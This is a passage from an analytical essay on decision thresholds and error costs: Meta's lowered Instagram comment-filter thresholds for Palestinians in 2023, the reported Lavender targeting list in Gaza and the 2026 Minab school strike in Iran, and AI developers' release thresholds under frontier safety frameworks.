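If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 80% meant Meta was acting as if wrongly hiding a comment were four times as bad as leaving a hostile one up. At 25%, it was acting as if wrongly hiding a comment were one third as bad as leaving a hostile one up, so the relative weight of a wrongly hidden comment had fallen twelvefold.

If 1,000 comments each score 30% and the scores are calibrated, 300 of them are hostile comments that break the rules and 700 are harmless. Instagram would have shown all 1,000 at the old threshold, but at 25% it hides them all, including the 700 harmless ones. The proportion of harmless comments among everything the filter hid would have been lower than this, because many comments score far above the threshold.

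The ratio may have fallen twelvefold because Meta thought missed comments had become more harmful, not because it cared less about the people it silenced. Meta could plausibly have thought so in October 2023, when people were posting taunts about murdered and kidnapped Israelis. A threat that is merely unpleasant in peacetime may also get someone killed during a war. If Meta judged hostile comments to be twelve times as dangerous as before, that would explain the new threshold even if it gave Palestinian speech the same weight as before.

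That argument supports the cut to 40% better than the cut to 25%. A threshold of 40% implies a cost ratio of two thirds, twice the ratio for the Palestinian territories. Relative to the hostile comments it might miss, Meta was therefore giving a wrongly hidden Palestinian comment half the weight of a wrongly hidden Israeli, Lebanese or Egyptian one. Meta used both thresholds during the same war, so a general rise in the danger of hostile speech doesn't explain the difference. Either Meta thought that hostile comments from Palestinians were twice as harmful as those from their neighbours, or it gave Palestinians' speech less weight, or the same score corresponded to a different probability that a comment was hostile in the two places.

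### Whether a surge in abuse explains the cut

The best defence of what Meta did is that the classifier's scores may have understated the chance that a comment broke the rules. A classifier learns from past comments, most of them harmless, and its scores reflect how common abuse was in those comments. If abuse suddenly becomes much more common and nobody recalibrates the scores, they will be too low. A comment that scores 25% may then have a much higher chance than 25% of breaking the rules.

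In ordinary times, a score of 25% means one hostile comment for every three harmless ones. Suppose hostile comments become ten times as numerous, while the number of harmless ones stays the same and each kind is worded much as before. There are now ten hostile comments with that score for every three harmless ones, so the true probability is 10/13, or about 77%, which is close to the old standard of 80%. On this view, Meta had hardly changed how it weighed the two errors and was only correcting for an outdated score.

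The correction depends on how much faster hostile comments grew than harmless ones. The table shows what happens when hostile comments rise tenfold and harmless ones rise by various amounts.

| Growth in harmless comments | Rise in the odds that a comment is hostile | True probability at a score of 40% | True probability at a score of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 87% | 77% |
| 2 times | 5 times | 77% | 63% |
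| 5 times | 2 times | 57% | 40% |
| 10 times | None | 40% | 25% |

The odds would have to rise twelvefold to bring a score of 25% up to 80%, but only sixfold for a score of 40%. The gap between the two thresholds could also have an innocent explanation. If the odds rose twice as much in the Palestinian territories as in the neighbouring countries, a score of 25% in the territories would have meant the same as a score of 40% in those countries.

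So it matters a great deal whether the reported surge was in the number of hostile comments or in their share. Ynetnews describes a five- to tenfold increase in the number of comments, and Meta's own published figures were also counts. JURIST's *Meta announces measures to curb disinformation and violence amid renewed Israel-Hamas conflict* (2023) reports that the company removed or labelled about 795,000 items in the three days after the attack, and that removals rose sevenfold. Removals are also a doubtful measure of abuse, because they go up when a company lowers its thresholds.

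Harmless comments almost certainly multiplied too. People comment more during a war, and most of what they write is grief, argument and news. Human Rights Watch notes that the volume of content "skyrockets" whenever violence escalates in the region. If harmless comments doubled while hostile ones rose tenfold, a comment scored at 25% had a 63% chance of being hostile, which still implies a cost ratio less than half the old one. If harmless comments rose fivefold, the chance was 40%.

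The calculation also assumes that the classifier scored harmless comments the same way as before. In wartime, ordinary comments contain more words about killing, bombs and Hamas, and those words may well raise their scores. The true probability at a given score would then be lower than in the table. New abusive slang could have the opposite effect if the classifier had not learned it and gave it low scores.

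I think rising abuse probably justifies part of the cut in the threshold, and perhaps most of the cut to 40%. It could justify nearly all of the cut to 25% only if harmless comments barely increased, which is hard to believe. Meta could settle this by asking Palestinian Arabic speakers to judge a sample of comments from that October that scored around 25%. But Human Rights Watch notes that Meta publishes no error rates for its automated moderation.

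Meta's explanation is that it lowered the threshold until results matched those in other countries, which sounds like aiming for a similar amount of visible abuse everywhere. That goal differs from minimising the total harm of both errors because it ignores how many harmless comments the filter hides. Where abuse is more common, or the classifier is worse at recognising it, people who write nothing hostile have more of their comments hidden.

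### Arabic and Hebrew before the war

Meta had good reason to doubt its Arabic classifiers. It had hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review how it had moderated content in May 2021, when planned evictions of Palestinians in East Jerusalem led to protests and then to fighting in Gaza. BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected by the moderation, and analysed cases in Arabic and Hebrew from Israel and Palestine.

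BSR's review, published in September 2022, found that Meta had enforced its rules too heavily on Palestinian content and had let through content inciting violence. It found no hard evidence that the bias was deliberate. SMEX, a digital rights group, quotes the review as saying that Meta's rate of proactively detecting potential violations was "significantly higher" in Arabic than in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had an Arabic classifier for violent or racist incitement but no Hebrew one. BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect than for others.

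People were not reliably correcting the software's mistakes. According to Gizmodo's report on the review, cases rose tenfold on peak days and Meta had too few staff who could read either language. The company may also have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect, according to The Intercept (2022). So by 2023 Meta knew that it would be short of reviewers in a crisis, and that its scores were least trustworthy for the people on whom it would soon use them most heavily.

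BSR had asked for a working Hebrew classifier, and in September 2023 Meta told the Oversight Board that it had one. According to Shtaya, the company acknowledged internally a month later that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments, because it lacked enough data. If so, the 40% threshold in Israel did little about hostile comments in Hebrew, since there were no scores to compare with it. The difference in treatment would then have been much wider than the gap between 40% and 25% suggests.

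Both kinds of error harmed many Palestinians. The Arabic filter was more likely to hide their harmless comments, while hostile Hebrew comments about them stayed up. 7amleh told The Intercept that it had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew since the start of the war. The missing Hebrew classifier reveals little about how Meta weighed the harms, but it suggests where the company had invested in accuracy. A classifier learns from examples that people have collected and labelled, and Meta had done more of this work for Arabic than for Hebrew.

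### How many people the filter silenced

No published figure shows how many harmless comments Instagram hid. Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 cases from October and November 2023 in which it judged that Facebook or Instagram had wrongly suppressed content. All but one involved support for Palestinians. The organisation had asked for cases of any viewpoint, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, but stresses that the respondents are not a representative sample.

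These cases are also weaker evidence about the comment filter than they appear. Most came from outside the region, and Meta most often cited its rule against spam. It cited hate speech, bullying and incitement much less. This may be because the hostile-speech filter made few mistakes, or equally because people don't report a comment that they don't know Instagram has hidden.

A larger collection has the same weakness. *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* (Kishtwari, 2026) reports on a study of 3,520 complaints to 7amleh. 7amleh could identify which rule the user had supposedly broken in only 1,144 of them. Without knowing the rule, a user can hardly argue that a removal was a mistake, and a researcher cannot trace the removal to a particular classifier or threshold.

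### Making each mistake less harmful

A deployer can protect people from false positives by raising the threshold, or it can leave the threshold alone and reduce the harm each mistake does. Meta partly reduced that harm in October 2023 by withholding strikes, the penalties it normally records against an account when it removes a post. An account with enough strikes loses features, becomes less visible or gets suspended.

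The Intercept quotes a finding from BSR's May 2021 review that users had accumulated "false" strikes from wrongful removals, which then made their other posts less visible. One classifier error could therefore reduce the visibility of a user's posts for weeks.

Meta acknowledged in October 2023 that it might remove harmless content by mistake, and said that "for some violations" it would remove posts without strikes (Fox Business, *Meta unleashes plan to control 'potentially unwelcome or unwanted' comments*). Removing a post without a strike reduces the harm of a false positive, so a somewhat lower threshold becomes reasonable. If strikes made up half the harm of a wrongful removal, dropping them would cut the ratio of false-positive harm to false-negative harm from 4 to 2, and the best threshold would fall from 80% to 67%. Dropping strikes could justify a 25% threshold on its own only if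 they accounted for eleven twelfths of the harm. That is implausible for a comment, because much of the harm of removing one is that nobody reads it.

The protection was also patchy. According to the Oversight Board's two decisions, Meta withheld strikes when it automatically removed videos that matched a bank of known footage. It is unclear whether this also covered the comment filter. Nabeel Shah, an Instagram user with 35,000 followers, shared casualty figures on 23 October 2023 and added that Hamas was an excuse for Israel's actions in the West Bank. Instagram deleted the post for supporting a dangerous organisation and put a one-year strike on his account. After The Markup asked about it the following February, Meta said the removal had been a mistake, and the strike disappeared.

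### The Oversight Board's decisions

The Oversight Board ruled on two removals in December 2023, the first cases it decided under its fast procedure. Both concerned videos rather than comments, but Meta had lowered its thresholds for posts as well.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns an Instagram video showing dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. A classifier removed the video as too graphic, and Meta's systems automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence was high. Nobody at Meta looked at the video until the Board chose the case. Meta then restored it behind a warning screen. The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake, but if the classifier's confidence really was high, it might have removed the video under the old threshold too. The handling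 of the appeal was arguably the worse failure, because relying on the same classifier again cannot correct its errors.

The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* reviews Facebook's removal of a video of a woman pleading with her kidnappers on 7 October, which a user had posted to show the horror of the attack. The system had correctly recognised the footage, which Meta's rules at the time banned whatever the reason for sharing it. The Board accepted the ban as a reasonable first response, partly because Meta had withheld strikes, but thought Meta should have relaxed it sooner. No threshold would have kept the post up because the rule itself had to change, and Meta changed it for a list of selected accounts about four weeks before changing it for everyone else.

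The Board did not object to lower thresholds in themselves, because it accepted that a crisis can justify temporary limits on speech. It said that withholding strikes against users' accounts helps keep those limits proportionate, but in the Al-Shifa decision it found this insufficient because people still could not share evidence of possible war crimes. Few journalists could get into Gaza, so footage from ordinary users was more valuable than usual. The war had made both wrongful removals and missed threats more harmful, so an argument for a lower threshold is incomplete if it considers only the threats.

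As of 11 December 2023, Meta had not restored the thresholds to their levels before 7 October. In its response to the ruling, *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), Meta said it would take no further action because it had already restored the video and the Board had made no recommendations. By December 2024, Meta had told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes from the start of the war, but it did not say when. The lower thresholds therefore lasted at least two months and possibly more than a year.

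### Users with little influence

The people whose comments Instagram hid were its own users, unlike most people in a police photograph database. Meta earns money from their attention, so it has some reason to keep them. They were still outsiders to the decision, because they had no part in setting the threshold and many could not tell that it had changed. 7amleh formally works with Meta on speech issues in the region, and Muslim employees protested internally when they learned of the 25% setting, but neither group had the power to stop it.

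More powerful groups mostly pressed Meta about the other error, missing comments that it should have hidden. The European Union was demanding that Meta explain what it was doing about illegal content. Robert Gorwa, a researcher on platform governance, told The Markup that companies get "publicly roasted less for over-removal than under-removal". If that is right, Meta suffers much of the harm from a hostile comment it misses, through regulators and bad publicity, but very little of the harm from a harmless one it hides. A company in that position will set its threshold too low even if it has no view about Palestinians.

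### What Meta has changed since

In its last update on the BSR review, published in December 2025, Meta (2025) counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented. The most relevant is a system, launched in November 2024, that sends Arabic content to the moderators most likely to understand its dialect. This should reduce moderators' errors, but it cannot help with comments that only automated systems assess.

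Meta has dropped two other recommendations since its previous update, citing higher priorities and limited resources. One was to give users more specific reasons when it applies strikes. The other was to track how common attacks on particular groups are, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. Regional data of that kind on hostile comments would have shown whether their share really rose in October 2023. Meta does not mention confidence thresholds in the update.

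A bigger change had come in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced looser moderation worldwide. He said the company would require much higher confidence before its filters removed content, and accepted that it would catch less harmful material as a result. This moved the thresholds in the opposite direction from the 2023 changes.

Complaints now focus on harmful content that Meta leaves up. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, argues in *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub* that the new policies have led to a dramatic increase in antisemitism and extremism on Meta's platforms. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a 2026 study of abusive comments that also found an increase. Meta disputes this and says its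 own data show that the prevalence of hate speech stayed stable throughout 2025. Prevalence is a share, and a figure of that kind would have helped to judge the cut to 25%.

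## Choosing military targets abroad: Gaza from 2023 and Iran in 2026

An army that bombs the wrong house cannot undo the mistake, whereas Meta could restore a comment that its filter had wrongly hidden. The people in the house also usually have no vote in the country that attacked them. Armies keep their thresholds secret, and most public knowledge of how Israel chose targets in Gaza and the United States chose them in Iran comes from anonymous officers and officials. The Israeli army and an American supplier dispute important parts of their accounts.

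### How Lavender produced a list of names

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. They described Lavender, a program that was trained on data about known militants and then searched surveillance records on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar traits. It scored nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group.

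The army had to decide how high a score would put someone on the list of possible targets. The list had 37,000 names at its longest. Officers told Abraham that the total kept changing with the army's definition of a Hamas operative, and that on days with too few targets they attacked at a lower threshold. Demand for targets therefore helped set the threshold, as staffing levels can.

By this account, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war. They judged 90% of the names correct, and the army then authorised wide use of the system. If that 90% precision also held for the longest list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants.

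Wrongly listing 3,700 people out of nearly 2.3 million is a false positive rate of about 0.16%, which would be impressive for a classifier. At a rate of 1%, nearly 23,000 people would have been wrongly listed. Most residents are women or children, whom the army could rule out easily, so the rate among adult men must have been higher.

Sampling error is the least of several reasons to doubt the 90% figure. A sample of 300 names would put the true figure between about 87% and 93%. The checkers' definition of a correct match matters more. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Officers said that the program sometimes picked out police and civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition of a militant, they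 may have counted a rescue worker on the Hamas government's payroll as a correct match.

Names just above the cutoff are also less likely to be correct than the average name on the list. Suppose the first 20,000 names were 95% correct and the full list of 37,000 was 90% correct. Then only 84% of the 17,000 added names would be correct. If the army lowered the threshold after checking its sample, the 90% figure no longer applied to the people it was adding.

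War may also have made the scores less reliable, because displaced families often change phones and addresses. A 2021 book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, lists frequent changes of either as possible signs of militancy.

### The army's account

Israel's armed forces, the IDF, rejected this description in a written response to the Guardian. They denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. They said that what the officers called a system is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of people whom the army may attack. They also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

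Parts of the two accounts are compatible. The army mostly describes its directives, whereas the officers described what they and their colleagues did under pressure. The directives could require independent checks even if some analysts spent only seconds on them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. But the officers described a program that scores people by how likely they are to be militants, and the army says it has no such program, so one side must be wrong on that point.

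Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the army opens its systems. Some of the officers' claims have more support than others. According to the Guardian's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, all six officers said that Lavender had played a central role, and four gave the figure of 37,000. The best-known figure for how long checks took comes from one officer describing his own routine.

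### List errors, bystanders and checking time

Discussions of Lavender often conflate three tolerances: the share of listed people who are not combatants, the number of bystanders the army will accept killing in a strike, and the time an analyst spends on each name. The 10% figure from the sample refers only to the first.

The bystander allowance applies even when the target really is a militant, so it is not an error rate. Officers told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The IDF denies making such assessments by category.

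The time spent checking each name determines how many wrong names the army removes before it attacks. In an extract in Longreads (2024), the officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had listed by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man who shared a militant's name. At that speed, a hundred analysts could check all 37,000 names in about two hours, whereas spending an hour on each name would take them 46 eight-hour days.

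To see how the tolerances combine, let q be the share of wrong names on the list, c the share of those that checking removes, and B the number of bystanders who die in each strike. If the army attacks everyone left from a list of N names, the number of civilians killed in mistaken strikes is

N × q × (1 − c) × (1 + B).

The 1 stands for the person wrongly listed. The table applies this to an invented list of 1,000 names, of which 100 are wrong, and assumes that every strike kills its target and the full number of bystanders.

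| Wrong names removed by checking | Bystanders killed per strike | Civilians killed in mistaken strikes | Civilians killed in correct strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2,100 | 18,000 |
| None | 15 | 1,600 | 13,500 |
| Half | 15 | 800 | 13,500 |
| 90% | 15 | 160 | 13,500 |
| None | 1 | 200 | 900 |
| 90% | 1 | 20 | 900 |

With an allowance of 15 civilian deaths per strike, a 10% error rate can mean far more than one civilian death for every nine militants. Each strike on a wrongly identified person kills up to 16 civilians, but the correct strikes kill far more civilians in total. In the second row, perfect checking would save 1,600 people, while cutting the allowance from 15 to 1 would save 14,000. If the officers' figures are right, the allowance mattered much more to civilians than the classifier's accuracy, which has had most of the attention.

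The allowance also implies a cost ratio. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a suspected junior militant, with a 90% chance that the identification is right, and expects it to kill 15 bystanders. Counting the 10% chance that the target is a civilian, the expected deaths are 15.1 civilians and 0.9 of a militant, so he is acting as if one junior militant's death were worth nearly 17 civilian lives. With 20 bystanders, the figure is about 22. The ratio could reflect the deaths he expects the militant to cause, or a low outsider weight for Gazans. Surveys that ask people to trade foreign civilians' lives against those of their own soldiers ask about that weight more directly.

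### What the figures cannot show

Multiplying the reported figures does not give a death toll. If the army had attacked all 37,000 people and killed 15 bystanders in each attack, 555,000 bystanders would have died, about a quarter of Gaza's population. When Abraham's article appeared in April 2024, Gaza's health ministry had counted about 33,000 deaths since the war began.

The gap exists mainly because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The allowance was also a ceiling, which many strikes would not have reached, and the officers said it applied at that level only for a time. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 3,700 presumed wrong names it attacked, so that figure is not a count of innocent people killed. Such a count would require a record of which names led to strikes and a later investigation of who each person was.

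The sample also could not have caught every kind of mistake. Officers told Abraham about strikes on houses the target had already left, which killed the family but not the militant. A check of the list would still have counted the target's name as correct.

### The school in Minab

The American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was a different kind of failure, with no reported score or cutoff. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school. American databases had listed the site for years as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

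*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) gives the best summary of what went wrong, drawing on Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Walls and separate entrances seem to have divided the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the note. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

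Estimates of the deaths range from 156 to 182:

| Source of the count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 children |
| Independent investigators | 157, including 123 children |
| Early press reports | 165 |
| Iranian state media | 182, including 168 children |

*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the first two counts, WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* gives the third, and the American television station KEYT reported the last. The lower figures are probably more accurate, because the two most detailed counts differ by only one death.

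The Pentagon has still not published its findings. Investigators submitted them in April to Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. An official told KEYT that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the department would hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November. In May, according to Shalev, Centcom's commander conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

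In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports. The mission said American forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not verified it well enough. It found no evidence of military use of the school. The mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in this strike and another that day on a sports complex in the town of Lamerd, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

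### Whether the software was at fault

American forces planned the opening attack with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest which unit should attack a target and with what weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

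According to Torpey, staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Some users expected Maven to flag old records and contradictions in the intelligence, although it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

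The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people rather than AI. Human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone asked. Without older images for comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

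These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, since they agree that the record was out of date when it reached Maven and that nobody corrected it. They differ over how much to blame a program that people trusted to do something it did not do. A tool can make a process less safe without making an error if its users check less carefully because they assume the tool is checking. The British police searches carry a similar risk if an operator passes on a doubtful match because they expect the investigating officer to catch it.

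Militaries made mistakes of this kind long before they had such tools. O'Connor recalls that the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Faster target selection can also overwhelm people, even if the software works as designed.

### A tolerance set by the checking budget

No public account shows anyone deciding what share of American targets could be wrong. But when reviewers have a fixed number of hours, the length of the target list can determine that share. For example, if 1% of the entries in a database are out of date, and an hour spent comparing old and new images always exposes such an entry, reviewers with too few hours to check every entry will tend to miss a larger share of the errors as the list grows.

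| Hours available for review | Targets | Out-of-date entries | Expected number that get through | Share of all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 20 | 15 | 0.75% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.95% |

Doubling the list from 1,000 targets to 2,000 triples the number of mistaken strikes. Cutting the reviewers' hours by 90% nearly doubles the number of mistaken strikes. Neither change requires anyone to write down a new error rate, and the officer who approves the list may not know that the rate has changed.

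The reports from Iran fit this pattern quite well. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace had reduced the time for further confirmation. Torpey also reports that staff working to reduce civilian harm had fallen by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people across the Defense Department. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Ten people spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would need two and a half working weeks, and one person would need 25 weeks. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

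More reviewers might still have missed the school. Given the older images Semafor described, extra time with the same outdated file may have been no help, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, which could send anomalies to a human. Such a check might have found the school in seconds. The budget for checking therefore has to cover updating and connecting databases as well as reviewers' hours.

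People also chose this risk when they decided how many targets to hit on the first day and when they cut the civilian-harm teams. They may not have known what error rate would result, but they could easily have foreseen that it would rise. The UN mission went further and concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and had acted recklessly.

A single disaster cannot establish the error rate. One school among more than 1,000 targets is less than 0.1%, but that counts only a mistake that became public, and nobody has published an audit of the other targets. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. According to the officers, the Israeli army checked a sample of Lavender's names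 before relying on them, but no report describes a similar test of the American target database.

Lewis added that armies rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and according to Torpey it has already caught some anomalies. If Palantir could build this within a few months, it was probably missing earlier more because the customer hadn't asked for it than because it was hard to build. This fits the expectation that deployers underinvest in accuracy when their errors mostly harm outsiders, although one case can't prove that this was the reason.

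### What the law of war requires

Three rules in the law of war govern these decisions. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit harm to civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Their fullest written version is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States have not joined it, but both accept the core of these rules as binding custom.

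None of the rules contains a permitted error rate, because each applies to a single attack and to what the attacker knew or could have found out beforehand. A commander who checks carefully but is deceived by the enemy may hit a school without breaking the law, while one who skips the checks and happens to hit a barracks may have broken the duty to take precautions. An error rate would count only the strike on the school as a failure. For the same reason, an attacker may not strike everyone on a list just because 90% of it is correct. Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, but the protocol does not define how much doubt is enough.

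A fixed allowance for bystander deaths is hard to reconcile with proportionality, which requires weighing the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of each strike. Killing 15 civilians might be lawful if the target is about to launch a major attack, but plainly excessive if he is a junior member asleep at home. An allowance could still be lawful if commanders treated it as a ceiling and also assessed each strike individually, as the IDF says they always do. However, the officers described something closer to standing permission to kill up to that number of civilians.

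The word "feasible" leaves the largest gap in the duty to verify targets. What an army can feasibly verify depends on its staff, its databases and the time before the strike, and in a planned opening attack it controls all three. If the duty required less of an army with fewer resources for checking, a government could weaken it by dismissing reviewers. The UN mission's reasoning leaves little room for that, because the mission faulted the United States both for failing to update the targeting intelligence and for failing to confirm that the building was still a military objective. But the mission is not a court, and Shalev reports that it wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply.

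## AI developers: thresholds for releasing and testing models

Before an AI developer lets an army or anyone else use a new model, it has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Its staff test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and then judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the abilities they find. Most of the people a wrong decision could harm have no say in it, and many live in other countries. Developers publish more about these decisions than armies publish about theirs, but they rarely put a number on the harm they would accept.

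### Wrongful release and needless delay

The names of the two errors swap with the wording of the test:

| Question the test asks | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model safe? | A dangerous model goes out | A useful model stays in |
| Is this model dangerous? | A useful model stays in | A dangerous model goes out |

It is safer to call the two mistakes wrongful release and needless delay.

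Nearly all the people harmed by a wrong release decision are outside the developer. Releasing a model that should have been held back harms people who may never have used it, such as the patients of a hospital that attackers break into with the model's help. If the developer delays a release needlessly, the harm falls on people who would have used the model, including the hospital's security staff, who might have found the flaw before the attackers did, and patients in countries with few doctors. The developer also has a stake, because it earns money from a release and loses money from a delay.

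Suppose a wrongful release does 99 times as much harm as a needless delay. A developer that counted all the harm would hold a model back if it had at least a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose the developer bears half the harm from a needless delay, through lost revenue, but only 5% of the harm from a wrongful release, through lawsuits and bad publicity. If it counts only the harm it bears, its threshold rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05 × 99), or about 9%. The developer would then release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, although the expected harm from releasing it is about five times the expected harm from waiting.

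Incentives can also make a developer too cautious. If most of the benefit goes to people who pay little or nothing, the developer may bear only a tenth of the harm from a delay. If a scandal would also make it bear half the harm from a wrongful release, it will hold the model back at a 0.2% chance of danger, which is too low a threshold. Revenue probably makes releasing too early the more common error, but that doesn't mean developers always do so.

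### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer can set its threshold on what a model can do or on how much harm it is likely to cause. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calls the first a capability threshold and defines it in terms of what the model can do and which safeguards would be adequate for it. It calls the second a risk threshold and defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm. For example, "the model can help a novice make a biological weapon" is a capability threshold, and "no more than ten expected deaths a year" is a risk threshold.

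Getting from one to the other takes several uncertain steps. Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 groups around the world attempt a biological attack each year. Help from the model would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point, and safeguards stop 95% of the groups from getting that help. The model then causes 20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, or one a century. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average, that is 100 expected deaths a year, ten times the limit.

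But a developer that counted only deaths in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, would expect 4 deaths a year if attacks hit countries in proportion to their populations, and the same model would pass. Whoever sets a risk threshold therefore has to specify whose deaths it covers. This isn't necessary for a capability threshold, because testers only check whether the model can give the help.

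Capability thresholds are popular because testers can measure what a model does in a laboratory but can only guess at the number of would-be attackers. Choosing a capability level still involves a judgement about acceptable harm, though nobody has to write it down. Industry respondents to the survey were less supportive than others of making the link between capability and acceptable harm explicit. Asked whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, they averaged −0.08 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), while everyone else averaged 0.70. Only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

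### What the frameworks accept and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has an unusually explicit definition of the severe harm it covers, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its working thresholds, however, are capability levels. A model that reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The framework does not specify how low the probability of thousands of deaths must be.

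The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows the same pattern. It lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release models beyond a capability threshold without the matching safeguards. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, weakened that promise. It separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on regular public risk reports.

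The wording of these documents covers foreigners reasonably well. Under OpenAI's definition of harm, thousands of deaths in Lagos are as severe as thousands in Los Angeles. But this doesn't give foreigners a say in the decision. At all three companies, employees or board members judge whether the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. A reasonable argument for this is that if attackers can already get help from one model, withholding a second prevents few attacks and deprives many legitimate users. But each developer can treat the others' releases as fixed. The public then ends up with roughly the risk tolerance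 of the least careful company, even if every other company applies its own rule honestly.

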